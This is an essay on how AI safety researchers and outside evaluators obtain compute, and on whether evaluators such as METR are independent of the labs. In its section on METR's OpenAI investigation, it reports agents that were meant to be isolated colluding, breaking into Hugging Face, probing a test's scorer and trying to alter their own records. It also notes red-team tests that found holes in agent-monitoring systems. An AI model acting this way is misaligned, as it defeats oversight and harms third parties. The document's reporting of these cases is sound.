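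California's public cloud, CalCompute, was still a plan when the state passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025. The law calls for a consortium to design CalCompute and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work. One stated aim is to support safe and ethical AI. That could give safety researchers a better claim to the computing power than they have under AIRR, but the law doesn't promise them a share.

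### Nvidia's gift

Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, made the largest gift for safety research. In October 2026 it promised Britain computing worth $250 million over five years, all for research into the safety and security of AI agents. Most will go to the wider community of British safety and security researchers. Part will go to Imperial College London and to the research groups BOLD, led by the University of Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London.

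Nvidia's gift of $50 million a year is 0.7% of the $7.33 billion Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the second quarter of 2026, a year of the gift would last less than 20 hours. By a rough estimate, Anthropic spends nearly $900 million a year on compute for its own safety research alone, about 18 times Nvidia's gift.

The gift is very large compared with what outsiders have now. At $2.95 per H100-hour, $50 million buys about 17 million hours, enough to run 1,900 H100s all year. That is over a third as many chips as Isambard-AI has, and safety researchers won't have to compete with other fields for them. If 200 safety researchers split the time equally, each could run nearly ten H100s constantly, or save up the hours and use several hundred for a week.

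The number of hours could change considerably because Nvidia has promised a dollar value rather than a number of chips. At the two H100 prices EconoTimes reported for October, $2.74 and $3.53 an hour, $50 million would buy 14 to 18 million hours. If rents rise over the five years, the gift will buy fewer hours each year unless Nvidia and the cloud companies agree on a fixed price. The commercial terms and the choice of British cloud companies are not yet settled. Nvidia will pay the companies for access, and since they are its partners, some of the money will probably come back to it through chip orders.

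The focus on agents leaves out some of the safety research that needs the most compute. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments with filtered training data, for example, studied what a language model learns, not how an agent behaves. They might still qualify because the programme covers the security of open models, but that would be a matter of judgement. The programme also includes research with Nvidia's own software for running agents securely. That research could be useful, but it gives Nvidia a commercial benefit that an ordinary charity wouldn't get from a grant.

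CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* describes the gift alongside Britain's attempt to lead in evaluating AI systems despite having no major AI developer of its own. Britain's AI Security Institute also supports outside teams through the Alignment Project, a fund it opened in July 2025 with £15 million, grants of up to £1 million and cloud credits from Amazon. A grant can pay for an engineer as well as chips, which matters to a group that has never run a job on hundreds of GPUs. Nvidia's announcement covers only compute, so a university would have to find the engineer's salary elsewhere.

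### A charity's cluster

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has given safety researchers free use of a cluster dedicated entirely to safety research. The cluster launched in 2023 with 256 A100s, equivalent to about 80 H100s. Nvidia's gift would buy more than 20 times as much computing power, but the cluster still had far more A100s than the typical university group.

A charity can choose projects that a government programme would turn down, such as an early idea with no obvious benefit to science or the economy. Its reviewers are also more likely to know the field. Applicants to Britain's open access call review each other's proposals, so a fusion physicist and a cancer researcher might review a proposal to study deception in language models. But a charity has to keep raising money to run and replace its chips, and its staff's views about which risks matter will influence who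 gets time on them.

### Credits and accounts from the labs

AI labs mostly donate access to their models rather than to chips that researchers can program themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both award researchers credits for using their models through an API, and run programmes that provide user accounts. In August 2026, Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted accounts for scientific research groups.

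Credits are enough for many tests. At the prices in Kapoor's study, $1,000 would pay for 20 rounds of the 1,344-answer test for misalignment on Claude Opus 4.1, excluding grading. The same amount would cover only one agent on eight benchmarks. Credits can also give researchers access to closed models, which Isambard-AI and Nvidia's gift can't provide. But credits don't let a researcher train a model from scratch or inspect its activations.

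Most of the labs' programmes are for scientists in general. The exception is Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, which the company set up for work on safety and alignment. In every programme the lab decides who gets the credits, so a researcher who plans to criticise a lab's model has to ask that lab for credits or pay for the queries. Paying is realistic for a $50 test but much less so for a $40,000 comparison of agents.

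### Whether an award becomes research

A programme can announce that it supported 900 teams without anyone knowing how many finished an experiment. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines what programmes tell researchers about getting from an award to using it. Olga Lavinda, who works in a chemistry department at Yeshiva University, started with 15 programmes and kept the ten that were open to applicants and met her other criteria. OpenAI or Anthropic ran six of them, universities or groups of universities ran three, and a public agency ran only one, NAIRR. She saved their public terms on 19 September 2026 and had them coded in two separate rounds with the help of AI models.

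Hidden conditions, such as a form that only a university's lawyers could sign, appeared only three times across the ten programmes reviewed. Nine programmes stated who could apply, so researchers could generally tell whether they were eligible. But six didn't say how long access lasted, and seven reported nothing about whether people used their awards or what came of them.

In Lavinda's coding of ten programmes, eight in the first round and nine in the second didn't clearly let researchers go from award to intended use without further action by their institution. Of the eight, one had a confirmed problem, one had a possible problem and six had unclear terms. None of the nine had a confirmed problem. Only half the programmes got the same result in both rounds. This is good evidence that the terms are vague, but it doesn't show that eight or nine programmes have a real barrier.

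Terms that are vague on one page may be clear on another. Both rounds recorded NAIRR's time limit as unstated, but the Argonne page and Dahan and colleagues' slides both give it as 12 months, so a determined applicant could have found it. This doesn't undermine Lavinda's point that programmes should explain their terms in one place, but her counts describe the pages she saved better than they describe the programmes.

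She also followed her own award, a workspace for 25 people at a US university. The university had a policy that staff should contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific data. The system created a ticket, but the university hadn't answered 18 days later and still hadn't when she published.

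One case isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and 18 days isn't long by university standards, but it could matter a lot for a short award. If one of Britain's three-month awards had already begun, the delay would use up a fifth of it. Lavinda points out that the company could count her workspace as awarded and the university could count her request as received while her students still had no permission to use the workspace. She suggests that programmes publish the proportion of awards that people use, how long awards take to start, and whether they are still working 90 days later.

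Universities with lawyers, security staff and an existing contract with the AI company can probably give permission faster. This could be one reason well-resourced universities use more public computing, though there are simpler ones. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at America's top-tier research universities made up about 71% of users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The article analyses 146 such universities in another comparison, while ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions.

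The 71% doesn't mean that reviewers favoured top-tier universities, which employ a large part of America's researchers and would be expected to have more users than a small teaching college. Measuring unfairness would require comparing their share of users with their share of the people who could have used the machines. The average user at a top-tier university took only about a fifth more computing time than the average user elsewhere, so the difference comes mostly from the number of users. The figures end before NAIRR began, and its start-up awards, which need only a short form and a two-week review, might attract more newcomers.

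### Whether public compute speeds up capability research

If most researchers use public chips to make AI more capable, a larger public programme could make dangerous systems arrive sooner, even if it also supports some safety work. Someone who thinks safety research is already behind would then want governments to give outsiders less compute and spend the money on something else.

Some public compute supports capability research. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited applications from "researchers developing frontier AI capabilities". Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* describes start-ups with time on Isambard-AI, including Cursive, which is building AI systems that improve themselves. Another, Cosine, is training a large model for writing software. Its chief executive said the company already had the people and data but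 had never had this much compute.

These projects seem unlikely to advance the frontier of AI through scale alone. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 320 times as many H100-equivalents as Isambard-AI has chips. Training Grok 4 on Isambard-AI would take about seven years, even if nobody else used the machine. A lab with a million chips wouldn't gain much from a public supercomputer, and its competitors couldn't use one to catch up.

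Ideas are more of a concern, because a lab can take a method developed on a few chips and use it on a million. In 2017 researchers at Google trained the first large transformer, the design behind today's language models, in three and a half days on eight GPUs. A university group with time on Isambard-AI could discover something just as useful to the labs. But keeping public machines small probably wouldn't prevent such discoveries, since many groups already have eight GPUs. More compute would let them test more ideas, and nobody has a good estimate of how much that would speed up progress in frontier AI.

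Governments could answer the objection by reserving part of a machine they already own for safety research. NAIRR's first call only gave safety research priority, but Nvidia has reserved its whole gift for it. A tenth of Isambard-AI would provide about 4.8 million GPU-hours a year, enough for more than 300 training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens each. The science department sets the access policy, so it wouldn't need to buy anything, but researchers in fields such as medicine and fusion would get less compute.

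Adding new chips for safety research can also free up computing time for capabilities work. Suppose safety researchers use 1 million hours on a public machine, and a donor gives them 3 million hours elsewhere. If they move all their work to the donor's chips, they gain 2 million hours, but the 1 million they gave up goes to other users, some of whom work on capabilities. Reserving part of an existing machine for safety research avoids this, because the added hours are taken from other users.

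Someone has to decide which projects count as safety research. BOLD, one of the groups that will share Nvidia's gift, works on helping AI systems learn and adapt, and SOFAIR explores new AI designs. Both could produce valuable safety research as well as more capable AI. Reviewers could ask applicants to propose an experiment that would help people understand a risk, and check afterwards that they ran it. That would be easier than proving that a project has no effect on capabilities.

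## Whether outside evaluators are independent of the companies

An outside evaluator can have plenty of computing power and still depend on the company it is checking. The company that donates the computing credits may also have chosen the evaluator, agreed to the questions and kept the right to delete parts of the report. Independence is easier to judge through specific factual questions: who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, who supplies the model and the computing power, who sets the evaluation questions, and who can block publication.

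### Four kinds of evaluator

Independence differs a lot between a company's own staff, an embedded evaluator, a non-profit that uses a company's credits, and a government institute with its own chips. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has worked both as an embedded evaluator and with a company's credits.

| | Company's safety team | METR's team embedded at Anthropic | METR's investigation at OpenAI | Government institute with its own chips |
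|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the evaluator | The company | Anthropic | OpenAI | The government |
| Pays the staff | The company | METR's donors | METR's donors | Taxpayers |
| Supplies the model | The company | Anthropic | OpenAI | The company, if the model is closed |
| Supplies the compute | The company | Anthropic, for work on its systems | OpenAI, as free credits | The institute, except for queries to a closed model |
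| Sets the questions | The company | METR, by Anthropic's account | Both, by agreement | The institute, within the access it gets |
| Can block publication | The company | Anthropic, for narrow categories of information | OpenAI, for anything non-public | The government, and the company if a contract allows it |

The company's own team depends on the company in every row of the table. Its findings may still be correct, but managers decide whether anyone outside hears about them.

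METR says on its website that it is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier labs. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. The companies whose models it tests also give it a lot of free tokens, but METR could probably afford to buy many of these. It depends on the companies more for access to unreleased models, because donations can't replace that access if a lab withdraws it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

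A government institute with its own chips can grade answers, develop attacks on open-weight models and analyse results without the developer seeing any of it. But a closed model normally runs on its developer's servers, so the institute still needs the developer's permission to test it. A government may also have interests of its own, such as attracting investment from the companies it evaluates. Public money can also support evaluators outside government, such as METR, which counts Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

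### The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. The incident, which happened while the agents were taking part in an evaluation, did not trigger California's reporting rules. Goyal and colleagues explain that the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

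METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, was on contract to METR from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
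3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions closely resemble ones METR published a day before the agreement, in a proposal for investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is reasonable, though a "yes" would suit OpenAI because it would put some of the blame on the test.

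The agreement left out other questions METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR believes a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

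The researchers originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit. The researchers then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If the investigation had ended after two days, they would have had to generalise from a sample that the company had selected.

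OpenAI also supplied the compute. The researchers took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free credits, nearly as much as O'Brien and colleagues paid for all the pre-training runs in their data-filtering study. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged 5 million, one person would need more than 150 years of full-time work to read all 1,300 or so.

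Speed mattered as well as cost. A donor could have paid for the tokens, but only OpenAI could raise the limit on how many the researchers processed per minute. OpenAI first set that limit at 40 million and later raised it to 400 million. Reading 6.5 billion tokens once would take 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the second.

The credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. They didn't notice it lying to them, but they couldn't rule it out. With their own chips, and OpenAI's permission to put the transcripts on them, they could have repeated part of the analysis with another developer's open-weight model.

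The researchers couldn't query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own staff couldn't use it either. A developer has good reason to lock away a model that has just taken part in an attack, but doing so limited what anyone could learn. To find out whether the test contributed to the behaviour, an investigator would ideally give the same model a different test and see whether it behaved better. METR couldn't do this with the main model and had to rely on records of what had already happened.

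### What the investigators could conclude and publish

Within these limits, the researchers gave preliminary answers to all seven questions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The researchers also found that many agents had looked for ways to alter their own records. They drew no conclusions about what in the model's training had caused the behaviour or whether OpenAI's fixes would prevent it from happening again. They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which they hadn't seen before it came out.

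OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version contained over 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so readers have to trust METR's paraphrases of some of the others. According to METR, OpenAI made no other redactions important to the conclusions, except those noted in the report.

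OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They acknowledge that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

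A contractual right to publish wouldn't remove that pressure, because a company could honour the contract and still not invite the evaluator back. A law requiring companies to admit investigators after serious incidents would remove much of it, especially if someone other than the company chose the investigators.

### The dispute over what embedded evaluators may publish

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to bringing in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with deeper access than the public has. He said that companies shouldn't control what these evaluators write when they make their main findings public. Within days, OpenAI also came out in favour of editorial independence for outside assessors.

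In the negotiations that followed, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Another source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

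Anonymous accounts of a negotiation are hard to check, but Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company decides what is confidential, this clause could cover almost any finding that came from inside access. In September, evaluators published a letter setting out their own minimum conditions, including control of their findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it.

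### Anthropic's terms for METR

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

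Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at level 1. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. A new evaluator therefore has to earn the right to publish freely from the company it evaluates, which creates an awkward incentive. Anthropic has a fair reason to be careful with organisations it doesn't know, but a third party could vet them instead.

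Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions. The operational condition is harder to apply to six people who use Anthropic's computers, offices and internal systems every day. It makes more sense for METR as a whole, which could continue its other work if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

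Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company accepts the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them. Clubic also reports that METR's embedded team works in isolation, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to review what its own team does.

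The concern about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

OpenAI has been slower to embed outside evaluators, but some have worked inside the company. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and three other assessors followed in November.

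### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR has both agreed and disagreed with Anthropic when reviewing the company's risk reports. METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage by its models were justified on balance. But METR (2026) concluded that a section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much about overall risk.

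METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public. METR had seen some of that evidence in other projects, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

A harder test of METR's independence came on 5 November, when it published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the rate for benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and was confident that faster growth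 in training compute hadn't caused it.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Someone without inside access couldn't have made that comparison, and an employee would probably have needed the company's permission to publish it.

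METR could publish an unwelcome conclusion, but readers can't fully check it because METR couldn't publish all the evidence. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions included some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. The redacted material includes the analysis of what might slow progress down.

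### Whether any rule gives evaluators compute

Laws and pledges on audits mostly deal with whether an audit takes place. Goyal and colleagues mention recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union that require audits or related assessments, and federal bills that would require audits of frontier AI companies. Illinois law also requires audits, as would the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. Requiring an audit doesn't by itself give the auditor any compute, and an auditor without any would have to ask the company for credits, as METR did.

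The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is even vaguer. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the one-page document doesn't specify how companies should carry it out. California's planned public cloud might help, but the law behind it doesn't reserve a share for auditors.

So far, evaluators have got frontier-scale compute mainly through voluntary agreements with the labs, such as OpenAI's with METR and Apollo. Anthropic gives METR's embedded team access similar to that of its own risk assessors, which presumably includes some compute. But Anthropic's own safety staff compete with other teams for chips, so METR's team could still have to wait for chips.

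A more specific rule could require the company to provide a minimum number of free queries at a minimum speed, because only the company can run a closed model. Public money could pay for separate chips on which auditors analyse the results, so that they don't have to rely on the company's model to do it. The sums needn't be large. The compute for ten investigations a year, each using as much as METR's, would cost about $4 million, or 8% of the yearly amount Nvidia has promised British safety researchers.

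Goyal and colleagues also see room for bargaining, since a company that refuses to show an auditor its model's internals might agree to more queries or compute instead. This would matter most to the many auditors who work outside the companies, because the few embedded ones already have deeper access. But a regulator couldn't set a standard rate for such trades, because the rate varied so much between models in the lie-detection experiments.

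### Whether company researchers could do the work instead

The case for giving outsiders chips is much weaker if company researchers can check frontier models just as credibly.

Commercial interest is one reason to doubt that outside evaluators are independent. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions to METR's November report by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The roadmap concern is about safety and may well be sound, but readers can't tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the business. Company researchers who wanted to publish the same details would face the same conflict.

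Companies can also withhold information without saying anything false. Anthropic had Claude, its own model, review one of its assessments of Claude models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude called the assessment largely faithful but criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident. Claude judged the incident to be among the most informative about the model's alignment, and said Anthropic could have published a more abstract account. The review gives readers one example of something important that Anthropic left out, though a model's review of its own developer isn't independent evidence.

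Outsiders may also be unable to repeat findings made inside a company. Besiroglu and colleagues found that industry authors release their code less often than academics do, and closed models make their work even harder to repeat. OpenAI has locked away the main model from the July incident, so nobody can rerun it to test an explanation of its behaviour. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

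There is also a good case for inside work, because insiders have the newest models first. METR's November findings depended on unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, and outsiders could study them only because the company allowed it. Labs sometimes do allow this, as when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

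Insiders also have far more compute. By a rough estimate, Anthropic's safety research uses about $17 million of compute a week, so the $71 million METR raised in six months would pay for about four weeks of it, with nothing left for salaries. Insiders also know how the data was produced. METR's team had to ask OpenAI's researchers how they had put together the transcripts before it could judge what was missing, and it spoke with nine of the researchers in some depth.

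Company researchers have also published unfavourable results without an outsider exposing them first. OpenAI disclosed in a conference presentation that its agents went on to compromise part of its own infrastructure in July, an episode that METR's investigation didn't cover. Anthropic published Claude's criticisms, including that a section of its assessment was "more reassuring than the full record supports". But the companies chose which cases to publish, and nobody outside knows how many they did not publish.

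The argument for outside evaluators is therefore much stronger for checking a company's claims than for finding faults in its models. An employee may know that a public report is too reassuring, but readers have little reason to trust the company when it says the report is not. Even very good researchers inside the company would find it hard to replace METR's comparison of the two versions of the August risk report.

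Outsiders can also help find weaknesses in a company's systems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its researchers had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents after attacking them for three weeks. A similar test at OpenAI needed two people. The evaluators didn't need their own cluster for either test, because they worked on the companies' systems. Extra employees with the same skills might have found the same weaknesses, but nobody has compared outside evaluators with additional staff.
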